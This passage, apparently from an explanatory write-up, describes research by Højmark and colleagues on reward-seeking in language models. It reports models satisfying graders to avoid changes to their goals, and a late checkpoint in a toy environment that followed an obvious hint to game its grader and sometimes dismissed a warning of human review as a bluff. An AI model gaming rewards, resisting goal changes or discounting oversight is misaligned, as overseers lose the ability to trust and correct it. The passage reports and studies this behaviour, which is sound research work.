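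A model might also try to satisfy its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count this as reward-seeking too. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that a model with a long-term plan would not follow such an obvious hint, because that would reveal its misalignment. The post's author replied that the model had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to think being caught would have bad consequences for it. When told that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, the late checkpoint sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.
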